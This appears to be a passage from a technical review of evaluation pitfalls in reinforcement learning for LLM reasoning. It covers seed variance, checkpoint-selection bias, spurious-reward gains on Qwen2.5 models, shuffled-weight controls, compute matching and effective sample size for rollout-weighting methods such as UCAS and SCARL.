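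Pass@k can show a more consistent gain across seeds than single-answer accuracy. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a method that gives rarer correct solutions more credit. On AIME, over three seeds, the method's pass@1 differed from GRPO's by −0.1, +1.0 and −0.5 points, while its pass@256 was higher by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3. The paper's main experiment used the second seed, which had the largest gains on both measures.

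Xie and colleagues ran four seeds for their main comparison on the larger model. Yi and colleagues used five seeds in their pilot but, like Ke and colleagues, report single scores in their main results.

Choosing the best checkpoint on the test benchmarks adds a further bias. Ke and colleagues evaluated each run every five steps and reported the best of 30 checkpoints, and *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026) follows a similar rule. If 30 equally good checkpoints had independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the best would look about two points better than it was. Neighbouring checkpoints share some of their error, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but SCARL's average gain was only one point. Using the same rule for every method removes the bias from the comparison only if all their scores fluctuate equally.

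This bias doesn't fully explain SCARL's lead in its main comparison, because SCARL also averaged 1.6 points more than the next-best method on pass@32 over the last ten checkpoints. It would be cleaner to choose the checkpoint using separate questions or to fix the training step beforehand. Registering the main measure in advance, as Sakib did for paired rollouts, also prevents researchers from choosing the most favourable one afterwards.

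In the largest matched comparison, a 12-seed study, Liang and colleagues tested eight selection and weighting rules against ordinary GRPO. The 95% interval for every rule's difference from GRPO included zero, so no rule was clearly better or worse. One rule gave unlikely tokens less weight, and two gave more weight to rollouts with large advantages. None of the eight combined a rollout's confidence with its correctness, so the comparison doesn't directly test UCAS or SCARL.

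The choice of benchmarks can partly reverse a ranking. Liang and colleagues ranked nine training configurations by their average on six mostly mathematical tests and again on 12 tests that also covered logic and more science. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33. This matters for UCAS, SCARL and uncertainty consistency because their experiments all used mathematics training data, with models of at most eight billion parameters.

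### When random rewards raise the score

Results on Qwen2.5 models need particular care because these models can improve even when rewards are random. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Some rewards that favoured wrong answers also helped, but Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from these flawed rewards.

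If rewards are assigned at random, every answer has an expected advantage of zero, so the average update without clipping is also zero. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping biases the update towards behaviour that was already likely. In their runs, the share of answers in which the model reasoned in code, without executing it, rose from 65% to more than 90%.

Later studies dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had seen the test questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that random rewards make the model retrieve stored answers. The gains may also be overstated, because a mismatched prompt format can make the untrained model look worse than it is. Chandak, Goel and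 Prabhu criticize *Spurious Rewards*, among other papers, for understating starting scores.

Contamination doesn't explain every case. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains on other model families and argues that the clipping effect is too small to account for them. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two OLMo checkpoints on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, 16 times each. The earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average. The later one started at 13.5% and gained 4.5 points on average, but its best run gained 66.5 points, reaching 80.0%. A researcher who saw only that run would greatly overestimate the effect of random rewards.

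Gupta and Joshi consider the cause an open question. They also note that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than the models.

These findings don't invalidate a comparison in which both methods use true rewards, since both would benefit from the same hidden ability. But a weighting rule might bring out that ability faster without making better use of the verifier. This concern applies more to UCAS because its main results all come from Qwen2.5-Math models. Ke and colleagues avoided that family's base models, and SCARL's average gains were 1.6 and 1.1 points on two Qwen3 models and 0.6 points on a Hunyuan model. A direct check would be to use the weighting rule with random rewards. If it still beat the unweighted baseline, at least part of its benefit would not depend on knowing which answers were correct.

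### Keeping the weights and removing the score

The most informative control randomly shuffles the weights among the correct rollouts and, separately, among the wrong ones. In the earlier UCAS example, it would shuffle the weights 0.71 and 1.12 between the two correct rollouts, and the other six weights among the wrong rollouts. The total upward and downward pushes stay the same, but the weights no longer depend on confidence. If training works equally well, the uncertainty score wasn't responsible for the gain. When a group has only one correct rollout, the trainer would have to swap its weight with that of the only correct rollout in another group.

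Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control in *Prospective Hindsight*. Their method has the policy predict whether its answer will succeed and gives more weight to rollouts whose result contradicts the prediction. In the control, they assigned the extra weight at random. In the table, accuracy is averaged over training, and the last column shows how often, near the end of training, the policy was wrong when it had predicted success. All figures are percentages.

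| Weights | Science accuracy | Tool-use accuracy | Failed predictions of success, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 57.7 | 34.2 |
| Random | 65.4 | 58.2 | 33.3 |
| Surprise, +50% | 65.7 | 57.3 | 20.9 |
| Surprise, +100% | 64.0 | 58.2 | 23.9 |
| Surprise, +200% | 65.8 | 58.2 | 24.9 |

Random weights produced most of the accuracy gain in science and matched the best result in tool use. The surprise score therefore added little accuracy, although it made the policy's predictions in science much more reliable. Without the random control, the whole accuracy gain would have seemed to come from targeting surprises.

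*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) provides better evidence that log-probability can matter. Its method, VEPO, beat GRPO by about 2.2 points in average accuracy on both a 1.5B and a 7B model. A control version removed the dependence on log-probability but still treated correct and wrong answers differently, summed over each rollout without dividing by its length, and had the same tuning budget. The control averaged 1.4 and 1.2 points below VEPO on the two models, and it scored lower with all three seeds. More than half of VEPO's gain therefore depended on log-probability.

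Another control keeps the confidence score but gives correct and wrong answers the same weight at a given confidence. SCARL's gain fell from 0.7 to 0.2 points in this test, which suggests that the link to correctness matters. A study needs both this control and shuffling, which tests the link to confidence.

The methods being compared also need the same total update size. A rule that only increases weights makes the reward stronger relative to any KL penalty, even if it chooses the rollouts at random. Normalising within classes, as SCARL does, removes this difference. Equal weights don't guarantee equal changes to the policy, because optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients and some rollouts have larger gradients. Researchers should therefore measure how far the policy moves at each step.

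A comparison at equal compute should count every rollout a method generates, including those it discards. Ke and colleagues trained every method for 150 steps with batches of 512 questions, but their DAPO runs drew 2,048 questions at a time before filtering. DAPO with SCARL therefore generated at least about four times as many rollouts per step as GRPO. DAPO with SCARL also beat DAPO alone, which is a much fairer comparison.

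### Effective sample size

Uneven weights make an update noisier because it depends on fewer rollouts. The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is each rollout's weight. Eight equal weights give 8. If one rollout has a weight of 4.5 and the other seven have 0.5 each, the weights still sum to 8, but the effective sample size is 64 / 22 = 2.9. For a weighted average of equally noisy, independent values, the result is as noisy as an equal average of about three.

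In the running example, UCAS's weights give an effective sample size of 7.7 and SCARL's give 7.8, so neither loses much. A filter that keeps 77 of 256 questions has an effective sample size of 77. Shuffling the weights doesn't change the effective sample size, which is another reason to use a run with shuffled weights as the baseline instead of an unweighted run.

GRPO concentrates its updates even without extra weights. Using the absolute advantages as w gives an effective sample size of 4Gp(1 − p) for a group of G rollouts with success rate p. For a group of 16, that is 16 when half the rollouts succeed but only 3.75 when one does. Weighting rules that strengthen lone successes would reduce it further. The formula ignores differences in gradient size, so researchers should also measure the gradient's variance directly. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Ke and colleagues report an effective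 sample size.

### Checking for luck

A rule can pass all these controls and still reinforce correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. To check for this, reviewers could grade the reasoning in correct rollouts without knowing their weights. Suppose they judge the reasoning sound in 60 of 100 correct rollouts that the rule upweighted, and in 75 of 100 other correct rollouts. The difference is 15 percentage points with a standard error of 6.5, so the rule probably favours flawed reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked reasoning by hand, but they were comparing a trained model with its base model. The papers on UCAS and SCARL report no such check of the correct rollouts they upweighted.

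Researchers could also have the model continue from partway through correct responses that the rule upweighted, then compare its success rate with that of fresh attempts. The NVIDIA researchers used such continuations to replace the reward, but nobody has yet used them to check a confidence-based weighting rule.

An easier test is to compare results on questions with guessable answers and questions with open answers, as Wang and colleagues did for SignBalance. For UCAS, the closest evidence comes from tests outside mathematics. The UCAS-trained model beat DAPO by 5.3 and 5.6 points on two programming benchmarks, where a guess almost never passes, and by 3.5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options. Better guessing is therefore unlikely to explain UCAS's gains, at least for the Qwen2.5-Math model that Xie and colleagues trained.
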